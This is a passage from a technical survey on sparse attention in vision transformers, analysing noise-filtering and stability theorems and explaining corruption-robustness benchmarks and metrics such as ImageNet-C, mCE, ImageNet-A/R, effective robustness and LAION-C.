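Wang and colleagues, who tested top-k attention in 13 vision transformers, also tried to prove that it filters out noise. One of their lemmas concerns the averaging step. It assumes that some of the image's patches are relevant to a given query and the rest are noisy. Each patch vector is a fixed mean plus independent random variation. All the relevant patches share one mean $\mu$, and the noisy patches have other means. The ideal output is $\mu W_V$, the value vector of an average relevant patch, where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces values. If attention keeps $k$ patches and a share $\rho_k$ of them is noisy, then with high probability the output $\hat{v}$ satisfies

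$$\|\hat{v} - \mu W_V\|_\infty \leq \mathcal{O}\left(k^{-1/2} + c\,\rho_k\right)$$

where the left-hand side is the largest error in any entry of the output and $c$ is a positive constant.

The $k^{-1/2}$ term is the random variation left after averaging, which shrinks with the square root of the number of patches. The $c\rho_k$ term is the bias from noisy patches, which pull the average towards the wrong mean. Averaging over more of them doesn't cancel this bias.

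A simple example shows the trade-off between the two terms. If all constants are 1 and 50 of an image's 196 patches are relevant, keeping 10 patches, all relevant, gives a bound of 0.32. Keeping 50, of which 10% are noisy, gives 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24. Keeping all 196, of which about 74% are noisy, gives 0.82. The best $k$ therefore lies between the extremes. Including a noisy patch also raises the bound much more than leaving out a relevant one. Starting from 50 relevant patches and no noisy ones, adding another relevant patch would lower the bound by 0.001, while adding a noisy one would raise it by 0.018.

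This is a reasonable argument for moderate sparsity, but its assumptions are stronger than they look. The formal version of the lemma requires $\sqrt{d}$ to be large compared with the unscaled scores, which confines every attention score to the range from −1/3 to 1/3. Within that range, no token can have more than about twice the weight of another, so the lemma compares top-k attention with something close to a plain average. Wang and colleagues say the problem is worst early in training, when relevant patches hardly stand out. In a trained head with score gaps of several points, softmax has already shrunk the weights of many noisy patches, and counting those patches overstates the harm they do. This may partly explain why DeiT-Tiny did best with about 100 patches, even though $k = 100$ in the illustration above would include at least 50 noisy patches and give a bound of at least 0.60.

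The proof also assumes that the random variation in the selected patches is independent with mean zero, but selecting patches by score violates this assumption. A patch's high score is usually due partly to random variation that happens to point towards the query, so averaging many such patches still leaves some variation in that direction.

The formal bound can't be exactly right either. Its bias term is negative when every selected patch is relevant and the gap between relevant and noisy scores is larger than the noise term. For large enough $k$, the whole bound would then be negative, but a distance can't be. The bound's general shape is still sound, since for a plain average it follows from elementary statistics, but its constants are unreliable.

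Another lemma in the same paper concerns whether the scores find the relevant patches at all. It models the query as a weighted sum of the relevant keys plus Gaussian noise. If each relevant key contributes enough to the query, then with high probability the number of patches that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring relevant patch is at most of order

$$n\,d^{-c_2}, \qquad 0 < c_2 < 1.$$

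Setting $k$ to this number keeps every relevant patch and drops most of the others. With $n = 196$, $d = 64$ and $c_2 = 1/2$, the number is about 25 times a constant that the lemma doesn't specify, so it doesn't help in choosing $k$. The lemma also assumes that the relevant keys, including their noise, resemble the query, so it doesn't show whether they still do after corruption, which is the question for robustness.

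### When corruption changes the scores

Suppose corruption changes the example's scores from (2.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.5) to (1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 0.0, −0.5). The first token now matches the query less well, and the irrelevant third token has the highest score. The table shows how the first token's weight and the combined weight of the two relevant tokens change. It includes top-3, which keeps both relevant tokens even if one irrelevant token outscores them.

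| Normaliser | First token, clean | First token, corrupted | Both relevant tokens, clean | Both relevant tokens, corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Top-2 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Top-3 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On clean scores, every sparse method gives the first token more weight than softmax does. After corruption, sparsemax cuts that weight from 0.75 to 0.10 and top-2 cuts it from 0.62 to 0, while softmax cuts it only from 0.50 to 0.23. If the first token held information that the second did not, top-2 loses that information entirely.

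Sparsity looks less fragile when judged by the combined weight on the relevant tokens. If the values are undamaged (1 for relevant tokens and 0 for the rest, as before), this combined weight equals the output, which should still be 1. Top-2 and sparsemax now do worse than softmax, but entmax does slightly better, and top-3 does best. Top-3 still benefits from dropping the two tokens that the corruption left at the bottom, and it has room to keep one irrelevant token without losing a relevant one. How much room a method has for extra tokens seems to matter more here than whether it produces zeros.

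How large does a disturbance have to be before the selection changes? *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026), a paper on efficient text generation, bounds the effect of a change in the query. If the query changes by a vector $\Delta_q$ and no key is longer than $K_{\max}$, then no score changes by more than

$$\frac{K_{\max}}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|\Delta_q\|.$$

Top-k keeps the same tokens as long as such changes are too small to close the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped one. In the clean example this gap is 1.3 points, so the top two tokens stay the same if every score moves by less than 0.65, but the third token's score moved by 1.4. Without such a gap, the paper's guarantee limits only how far the softmax weights can shift and doesn't establish which tokens are kept. Corrupting an image is also a harsher test than changing one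 query, because it changes the keys too.

### Stability theorems

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* extends this kind of reasoning to the attention output. The aim is to find a constant $\lambda$ such that the output never changes by more than $\lambda$ times the change in the input. The smaller the constant, the more stable the layer.

Ordinary attention has no such constant that works for all inputs. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, the bound grows with the length of the input and with the size of its vectors. The stability theorems therefore assume that no token vector is longer than $\Xi$, that the matrix which produces the scores has a norm of at most $\Gamma$, and that the value matrix has a norm of at most $\Upsilon$. They also use the score range $\delta$, which is the largest difference between two scores among the tokens that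 a query attends to. For full attention, the result is

$$\lambda_{\text{full}} = e^{\delta_{\text{full}}}\,\Upsilon\,(2\Gamma\Xi^2 + 1).$$

Now take a fixed sparse pattern in which each query attends to $k$ tokens and each token receives attention from $k$ queries. A sliding window is roughly like this. The theorem gives

$$\lambda_{\text{fixed}} = e^{\delta_{\text{fixed}}}\,\Upsilon\,(2\Gamma\Xi^2 + 1).$$

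The guarantee does not depend on how many tokens share the weight. With fewer tokens, the bound on how strongly each weight reacts to a change in scores goes up, but each disturbed token reaches fewer queries, and the two effects cancel. A fixed pattern gets a better guarantee only if the tokens inside it have similar scores. A window can't ensure that, because adjacent tokens can have very different scores.

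Top-k attention, in contrast, picks tokens with similar scores on purpose. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between a kept score and a dropped one, and suppose that at most $\beta k$ queries attend to any single token. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{top-}k} = e^{\delta_{\text{top-}k}}\,\Upsilon\left(\beta + 2\Gamma\Xi^2(\beta+1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\Delta}\right)\right).$$

The smaller score range helps exponentially, but top-k also introduces a factor of $1 + 1/\Delta$ because tokens can change places. For a kept token and a dropped one to swap, their scores must together move by at least $2\Delta$. The smaller the gap between kept and dropped scores, the smaller the disturbance needed to cause a swap, which can move a lot of weight from one token to another.

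Suppose, using made-up but plausible values, that the full score range is 5.7 points, about the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in a language model, that $2\Gamma\Xi^2$ is also 5.7, and that $\beta = 2$. With a gap of 0.5, top-k has the better guarantee as long as the kept scores lie within 3.6 points of each other. With a gap of 0.1 they must lie within about 2.4 points, and with a gap of 0.01 within about 0.15. A large $\beta$ also weakens the guarantee, so it's a bad sign if most queries pick the same few tokens.

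A more basic problem for image noise is that the theorem requires a positive gap $\Delta$ for every input it covers. If an image changes gradually until top-k selects different tokens, a kept token and a dropped token must tie at some point. The gap there is zero, so no positive $\Delta$ can cover all of these images. The guarantee therefore suits separate inputs, such as sequences from a finite vocabulary, better than images with arbitrary amounts of noise.

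The theorems are meant mainly to explain faster training, so the relevant constant measures how much the output changes when the model's parameters change. In the paper's analysis, top-k improves this constant under fairly mild conditions, while the improvement in sensitivity to inputs is more modest. The experiments also concern learning, and compare full attention, fixed patterns and top-k on eight synthetic tasks, such as evaluating nested list operations. Top-5 attention reached 95% training accuracy in fewer epochs than full attention, 121 against 167 on the list task and 6 against 53 on the task where it helped most. Fixed patterns brought no consistent benefit.

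On new examples of the list task, final accuracy was 31.3% with top-5 attention and 28.9% with full attention. On four of the eight tasks, accuracy on new examples was close to chance with every kind of attention. Training and test inputs came from the same distribution and were not perturbed. The results are good evidence that choosing tokens by content can speed up learning, but the experiments did not test whether it protects a trained model from noise.

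### Information loss and capacity

Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, try to put the cost and the benefit of sparsity into one analysis. Their measure of cost starts from the share of softmax weight that a sparse method discards, which they call $\alpha$ (the same quantity as $\varepsilon$ above). They prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, depends only on this share. Writing $r = 1 - \alpha$ for the share of the weight that the method keeps, the divergence is

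$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,r\log r - (1+r)\log(1+r)\,\right] + \log 2.$$

The divergence is 0 when a method discards nothing and approaches its maximum of about 0.69 as $\alpha$, the share of attention weight discarded, approaches 1. Fan and Tan measured $\alpha$ in GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens, keeping 32 tokens per query. Keeping the 32 highest-scoring tokens left out 20% of the weight and gave a divergence of 0.086. A sliding window left out 63%, with a divergence of 0.345, and a random selection left out 97%, with a divergence of 0.647.

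These figures clearly show that choosing tokens by content preserves far more of what dense attention does, but not whether it preserves what the task needs. Calling the discarded weight "information loss" assumes that dense attention is correct. If the discarded tokens are noise, the aim is to depart from dense attention.

The share of attention weight retained can also overstate how well a sparse method works. Ruiz Williams tested one on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. For each query, the method kept 97 positions: the first token, the latest 64, and two blocks of 16 chosen for their similarity to the query. In the three layers examined on one text, it retained between 89% and 95% of the attention weight, almost as much as the best possible choice of blocks. Yet in a separate test of recalling facts from the context, dense attention got 27 of 45 right and the sparse method got 8. The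 first token and the recent text, which the method keeps whatever the question is, held 69% to 85% of the total weight, so the answer can evidently depend on a few percent of the weight elsewhere.

Sparsity's benefit, in Fan and Tan's analysis, is reduced capacity. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. A class that can match anything is more likely to memorise its training data. For inputs of $L$ tokens, $M$ of which each query uses, and $n$ training examples, their bound is proportional to

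$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi} + \sqrt{1 + \log(3L/M)}\right)\sqrt{M/n}.$$

For an image of 196 patches, using only 98 lowers the capacity bound by 23%, and using 20 lowers it by 59%. Keeping fewer tokens thus leaves less room for memorisation but discards more weight. As a compromise, Fan and Tan suggest letting $M$, the number of tokens kept, grow with the square root of the input's length. This is not strictly an optimum, because the divergence and the capacity bound have different units and the analysis never combines them into a single error to minimise.

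The capacity result covers only fixed patterns, in which the choice of tokens can't depend on the input. In the class of functions that Fan and Tan analyse, the weights can't depend on it either. They make this restriction because top-k selection can be discontinuous, which their method of proof doesn't handle, and they describe the result as a baseline for methods that select tokens by content. The result therefore doesn't cover selection by content, which was supposed to make sparse attention robust. The bound also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so a small gap between training and test error on clean photographs would be little evidence about error on foggy ones.

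Fan and Tan fitted sparse attention models to random Gaussian data and compared the error on the training data with the error on new random data. The gap widened as $M$ increased, as the theory predicts. Since random data contain nothing to learn, the gap measures how much a model can memorise, not how well it recognises something partly hidden by noise.

One of their side results seems to contradict *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*. For a fixed pattern, they bound a layer's sensitivity to its input by an expression that grows with $M$, which suggests that attending to fewer tokens makes the layer more stable even if the tokens are chosen badly. The dependence on $M$ comes from a loose step in the proof, which multiplies the largest change in any score by the number of tokens. With softmax over a fixed set of tokens, the total change in the weights is at most the largest change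 in any score, regardless of the number of tokens. Using this fact removes $M$ from the bound, and the two papers then agree that attending to fewer tokens does not by itself make the layer more stable.

### The ranking has to survive

What the theory does support is a condition on the scores. Let $m$ be the gap, on the clean input, between the lowest-scoring relevant token and the highest-scoring irrelevant one, and let $\eta$ be the largest change that corruption makes to any score. If

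$$m > 2\eta$$

then every relevant token still outranks every irrelevant one after the corruption. Top-k attention with the right $k$ will drop only irrelevant tokens, and the averaging argument of Wang and colleagues applies in full. Sparsemax and entmax need a little more, because they may also drop a relevant token whose score is far below the highest.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Top-k can tolerate some reordering if $k$ exceeds the number of relevant tokens, as top-3 did in the example, but most of the extra places will go to noise tokens.

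Distractors are easier for sparse attention to handle than corruption, at least in the first layer, because sparsity can fail only if a distractor itself scores highly. Corruption can both lower the relevant scores and raise the irrelevant ones, and the shifts in attention that Guo and colleagues observed suggest that this happens in trained models. Sparse attention should reduce error under corruption only in models that still score the relevant tokens above the cutoff.

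## How is robustness to corruption and distribution shift measured?

Researchers usually measure robustness by how many more images a model gets wrong when the images are corrupted. They can't easily check whether the model still scores the relevant tokens highest, because nobody has labelled every patch of ImageNet as relevant or irrelevant. The result depends a good deal on whether the training data included similar images and on how the score adjusts for the model's accuracy on clean images.

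### ImageNet-C

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by running 15 corruption programs on the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

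Each program runs at five severities. The validation set has 50,000 images, so ImageNet-C contains 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million images. Orhan and Lake (2019) give the same total in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption within a severity, so each foggy image has its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the corruptions are not perfectly separate. An image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight compression damage.

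Corruption can be hard to notice at the lowest severity and can completely obscure the object at the highest. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, therefore leaves out severity 5. An average over all five severities includes some images that no model could reasonably classify.

### Corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images that a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than extra brightness does), so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model. They chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error is

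$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c.$$

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. Relative mCE therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds. It averages

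$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

over the same 15 corruptions.

Suppose a model's error rates at the five severities of fog add up to 200, and AlexNet's add up to 400. The model's corruption error is 200/400 = 50%. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error once for each severity. If the model gets 20% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong, this leaves 200 − 100 = 100 for the model and 400 − 217.5 = 182.5 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 100/182.5, or about 55%. The model makes half as many errors as AlexNet in fog, but the increase in its errors due to fog is more than half of AlexNet's, so part of its lead comes from clean accuracy.

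In real networks the two scores can disagree much more than this.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it is more accurate on clean ones. Corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage on corrupted images.

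Relative mCE has its own bias in favor of weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 percentage points, while a model with 20% clean error can lose 80. A model that got every clean image wrong would have a perfect relative mCE of zero.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. If AlexNet's average error on a corruption is 50%, reducing a model's error by one point lowers its corruption error by 2 points. If AlexNet's average error is 90%, the same improvement lowers it by only 1.1 points. Some researchers therefore prefer plain averages. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the average error next to mCE, and notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. A one-point difference between two papers may therefore be due entirely to their pipelines. Comparing a model with and without a modification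 in the same pipeline is much safer.

### The rule against training on the corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask anyone who does it to say so. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur doesn't prepare it well for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions can get a good mCE and still fail on a new corruption. Researchers may train with cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the test set, such as uniform noise. They can tune their methods on four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

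The extra corruptions can also serve as the test when the usual 15 have been used in training. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained "teacher" networks on the 15 corruptions, then trained "student" networks on clean images to copy the structure of the teachers' internal representations. The students could have learned something about the 15 corruptions indirectly, so Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested them on the other four and on clean images.

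The rule doesn't settle every case, because a distortion permitted in training can closely resemble a test corruption, as uniform noise resembles Gaussian noise. One check is to test on a second collection of corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), which is more varied and less like the first. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of test for datasets of smaller images. When it adds noise to training images, it leaves out every type of noise that the tests contain.

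Results in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the second test is worth running. The paper proposes a training method that favours the internal features that change least when an image is corrupted, then creates variations of them. The table gives the results before and after applying the method.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C̄ (%) |
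|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| VGG19 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 86.2 → 84.9 | 86.4 → 86.6 |
| Network trained with AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |

AugMix is an older method that trains on mixtures of altered images. Adding the new method to it lowered mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C̄. VGG19, by contrast, improved more on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. So an improvement on 15 corruptions that were not used in training does not guarantee an improvement on others.

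Yang and colleagues also lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a more recent network, from 53.6% to 50.7%, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%. Its error rate on ImageNet-C is still about half of AlexNet's, so the benchmark is far from solved for networks of this kind.

### Do predictions stay the same?

ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published together with ImageNet-C, measures whether a model changes its answer when the image hardly changes. For each validation image there are sequences of more than 30 frames, made with ten mild perturbations. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time, and in another it slowly gets brighter. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability for a perturbation $p$ is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels:

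$$\text{FP}_p = \frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs with different labels}}{m(n-1)}.$$

In the noise sequences, frames don't develop from one another, so each is compared with the clean first frame. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. When only the scale of the picture changed, ResNet-18's prediction differed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0%.

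A model that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate is useful only alongside accuracy. A change to a real network can also improve one and worsen the other. Adding batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, improved VGG-19's accuracy on ImageNet-C but worsened its flip rate on ImageNet-P. The flip rate could be especially informative for sparse attention, because sudden jumps in top-k weights should cause flips if they affect the final answer.

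Researchers can also compare a model's predictions for the clean and corrupted versions of each image in ordinary corruption benchmarks. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates harmful flips, from right to wrong, from corrections, from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy is the difference between the two. If a corruption causes harmful flips on 12% of images and corrections on 4%, accuracy falls by 8 points, the same as with 8% harmful flips and no corrections, even though twice as many images have changed between right and wrong. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. A prediction can stay correct while its confidence falls below the system's acceptance threshold, so the system rejects a right answer.

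### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

Distribution shift can also occur in undamaged images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. The researchers removed photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For example, they began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a limit on repeated mistakes of the same kind left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of these by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for the graduate students who built the set.

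Many of the mistakes classifiers make on ImageNet-A involve the background. For example, they associated snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. ImageNet-A is therefore closer to a test of distractors, which sparse attention seems best suited to handle, than a test of corruption.

ImageNet-A scores need careful interpretation, however, because the dataset's difficulty depends on ResNet-50. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A modification that slightly improves a model overall can therefore look like a large gain in robustness.

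ImageNet-R tests robustness to changes in style. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

### Allowing for clean accuracy

Relative accuracy is a model's accuracy on corrupted images as a percentage of its accuracy on clean ones. It is a simple way to compare models whose clean accuracy differs. For example, a hypothetical model A that classifies 80% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones correctly has a relative accuracy of 75%. A hypothetical model B that classifies 65% and 52% correctly has a relative accuracy of 80%. Model B keeps more of its accuracy, but model A is still the better choice for classifying corrupted images, such as foggy photographs,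 because it gets more of them right.

The same reversal occurs on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations was 74.9% accurate on photographs and 31.4% accurate on renditions, compared with 92.1% and 36.1% for the ordinary version. The adversarially trained model has higher relative accuracy (42% against 39%) but classifies fewer renditions correctly. The gap in percentage points can be just as misleading. Adding an attention module called CBAM lowered the error on both photographs and renditions, yet the gap between them widened from 56.0 to 56.2 points because the error on photographs fell more.

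Relative accuracy doesn't fully remove the influence of clean accuracy either, because more accurate models often keep a larger share of it. Effective robustness compares a model with what is normal for its clean accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

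where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from the standard accuracy. They estimated it from 78 ImageNet models without special robustness training, by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the two accuracies.

To continue the invented example, suppose that corrupting the images multiplies an ordinary model's odds of a right answer by 0.36. A model with 80% accuracy on clean images has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds on corrupted images are 1.44 to 1, which is 59% accuracy. The table adds a third model.

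| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Relative accuracy (%) | Expected corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 60 | 75 | 59 | +1 |
| B | 65 | 52 | 80 | 40 | +12 |
| C | 85 | 66 | 78 | 67 | −1 |

Each measure ranks the models differently. Model C has the highest corrupted accuracy and beats model A on relative accuracy, but it does slightly worse than an ordinary model with 85% clean accuracy would. Model B has by far the highest effective robustness but the lowest corrupted accuracy of the three.

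Because of cases like model B, Taori and colleagues also ask whether a modification raises accuracy on the shifted test at all. They call this difference relative robustness, which is easy to confuse with relative accuracy:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here $f'$ is the modified version of model $f$. Effective and relative robustness can disagree. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they were more accurate on this test than their low clean accuracy would predict, but less accurate than the models they were modified from.

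For sparse attention, the most useful evidence compares the clean and corrupted accuracy of the same model trained in the same way with softmax and with the sparse method. If the sparse method raises both accuracies by about the same amount, it has made the classifier better but not clearly more robust. Effective robustness is harder to use here because it requires many comparable models to establish what corrupted accuracy is normal for a given clean accuracy.

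### Is ImageNet-C still a shift?

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. Many current models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including plenty that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A good score on ImageNet-C might therefore mean that a model saw these kinds of corruption during training.

A similar problem came up early with ImageNet-R. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images can improve accuracy on it, but Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions like those in the benchmark. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the usual training set, lowered ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* therefore doesn't count the Instagram result as evidence that pretraining in general makes models robust.

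Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make the same argument about ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images that resemble those in ImageNet-C. They also measured how far ImageNet-C is from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features that an image encoder extracts from two sets of images. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C.

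This is fairly convincing evidence that ImageNet-C is a smaller shift than it used to be, but weaker evidence that it is no shift at all. The search shows that such images exist, not how common or severe they are. Because both benchmarks start from ImageNet, the distances also include any difference between undistorted ImageNet and LAION photographs.

Two studies from 2026 differ on how much common corruptions harm vision models. *SwordBench* tested CLIP and other models on all 19 corruptions. At severity 4, only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy, although the test involved just two visual concepts. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness, and found them generally not robust. The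 study mainly measured how much the edits changed a model's internal representation of an image, which is a stricter test than checking whether the predicted class changes. But the edits also made classification less accurate, so seeing compressed images in training evidently doesn't make a model immune to compression.

ImageNet-C is a reasonable test of robustness for vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, as long as the distortions used in training don't imitate the benchmark's corruptions. For models trained on web images, a high score could reflect familiarity with those corruptions, robustness, or both.

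### LAION-C

Li and colleagues tried to avoid the exposure problem by using distortions so strange that they should be rare even on the web. Their dataset, LAION-C, applies six such distortions, each at five intensities, to images from 285 ImageNet classes merged into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. With 273 images per broad class, this gives just over 131,000 distorted images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which gives about 6% accuracy with 16 classes.

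They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The best person and the best model vary across rows.

| Distortion | What happens to the image | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 58.0 | 53.6 |
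| Glitched | Regions and colour channels shift sideways | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines replace the detail | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter and darker | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the object | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover the object | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and are far ahead on the others. Overall, EVA, a large vision transformer, scored highest at 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. People might have done better with more time to look, but a few seconds are unlikely to explain the models' 40-point lead on geometric shapes.

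Models may be getting there by a different route from people. Li and colleagues compared which images each got wrong, using a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each gets 60% of the images right, chance agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so 70% observed agreement gives $\kappa \approx 0.38$. In the experiment, $\kappa$ was at most about 0.45.

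The background is a likely reason for the difference. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models rely on whatever background is still visible. This makes it harder to test sparse attention with LAION-C. Sparse attention should drop the stickers, which are intact but irrelevant patches, but a model that also drops the background could lose the information it needs to classify the image.

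Most of the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on ImageNet training images with LAION-C's distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, is therefore useful only for testing models that haven't been trained on its distortions.

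*Back to Source* (2026) uses the benchmark to test methods that let a model adapt to new conditions while in use. It applies the distortions to additional datasets and draws the mosaic tiles and stickers from a smaller pool of 5,000 images, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. The distortions are also no longer new to a model that adapts to them during the test.

LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. A method that clearly helps on one benchmark therefore has a decent chance of helping on the other, although Li and colleagues stress the disagreements between the rankings.

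A more serious objection to LAION-C is that performance on artificial distortions may be a poor predictor of performance on ordinary ones. One of its distortions covers a photograph with 1,200 pieces of other photographs, an effect that cameras don't produce. A good score suggests that a model can cope with something unexpected, but a person choosing a model for foggy roads would want to know how it performs on foggy images.

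A milder version of this objection applies to ImageNet-C, because its fog is also computer-generated. Taori and colleagues compared the effective robustness of models on image corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs that imitates the original ImageNet test set, and found a correlation of only 0.24. ImageNetV2 doesn't consist of foggy or blurred pictures, so this is better evidence about distribution shift in general than about real corruption. For blur, however, *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that results on synthetic blur do track results on blurry photographs from Flickr.

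## Do image models with sparser attention withstand corrupted images better?

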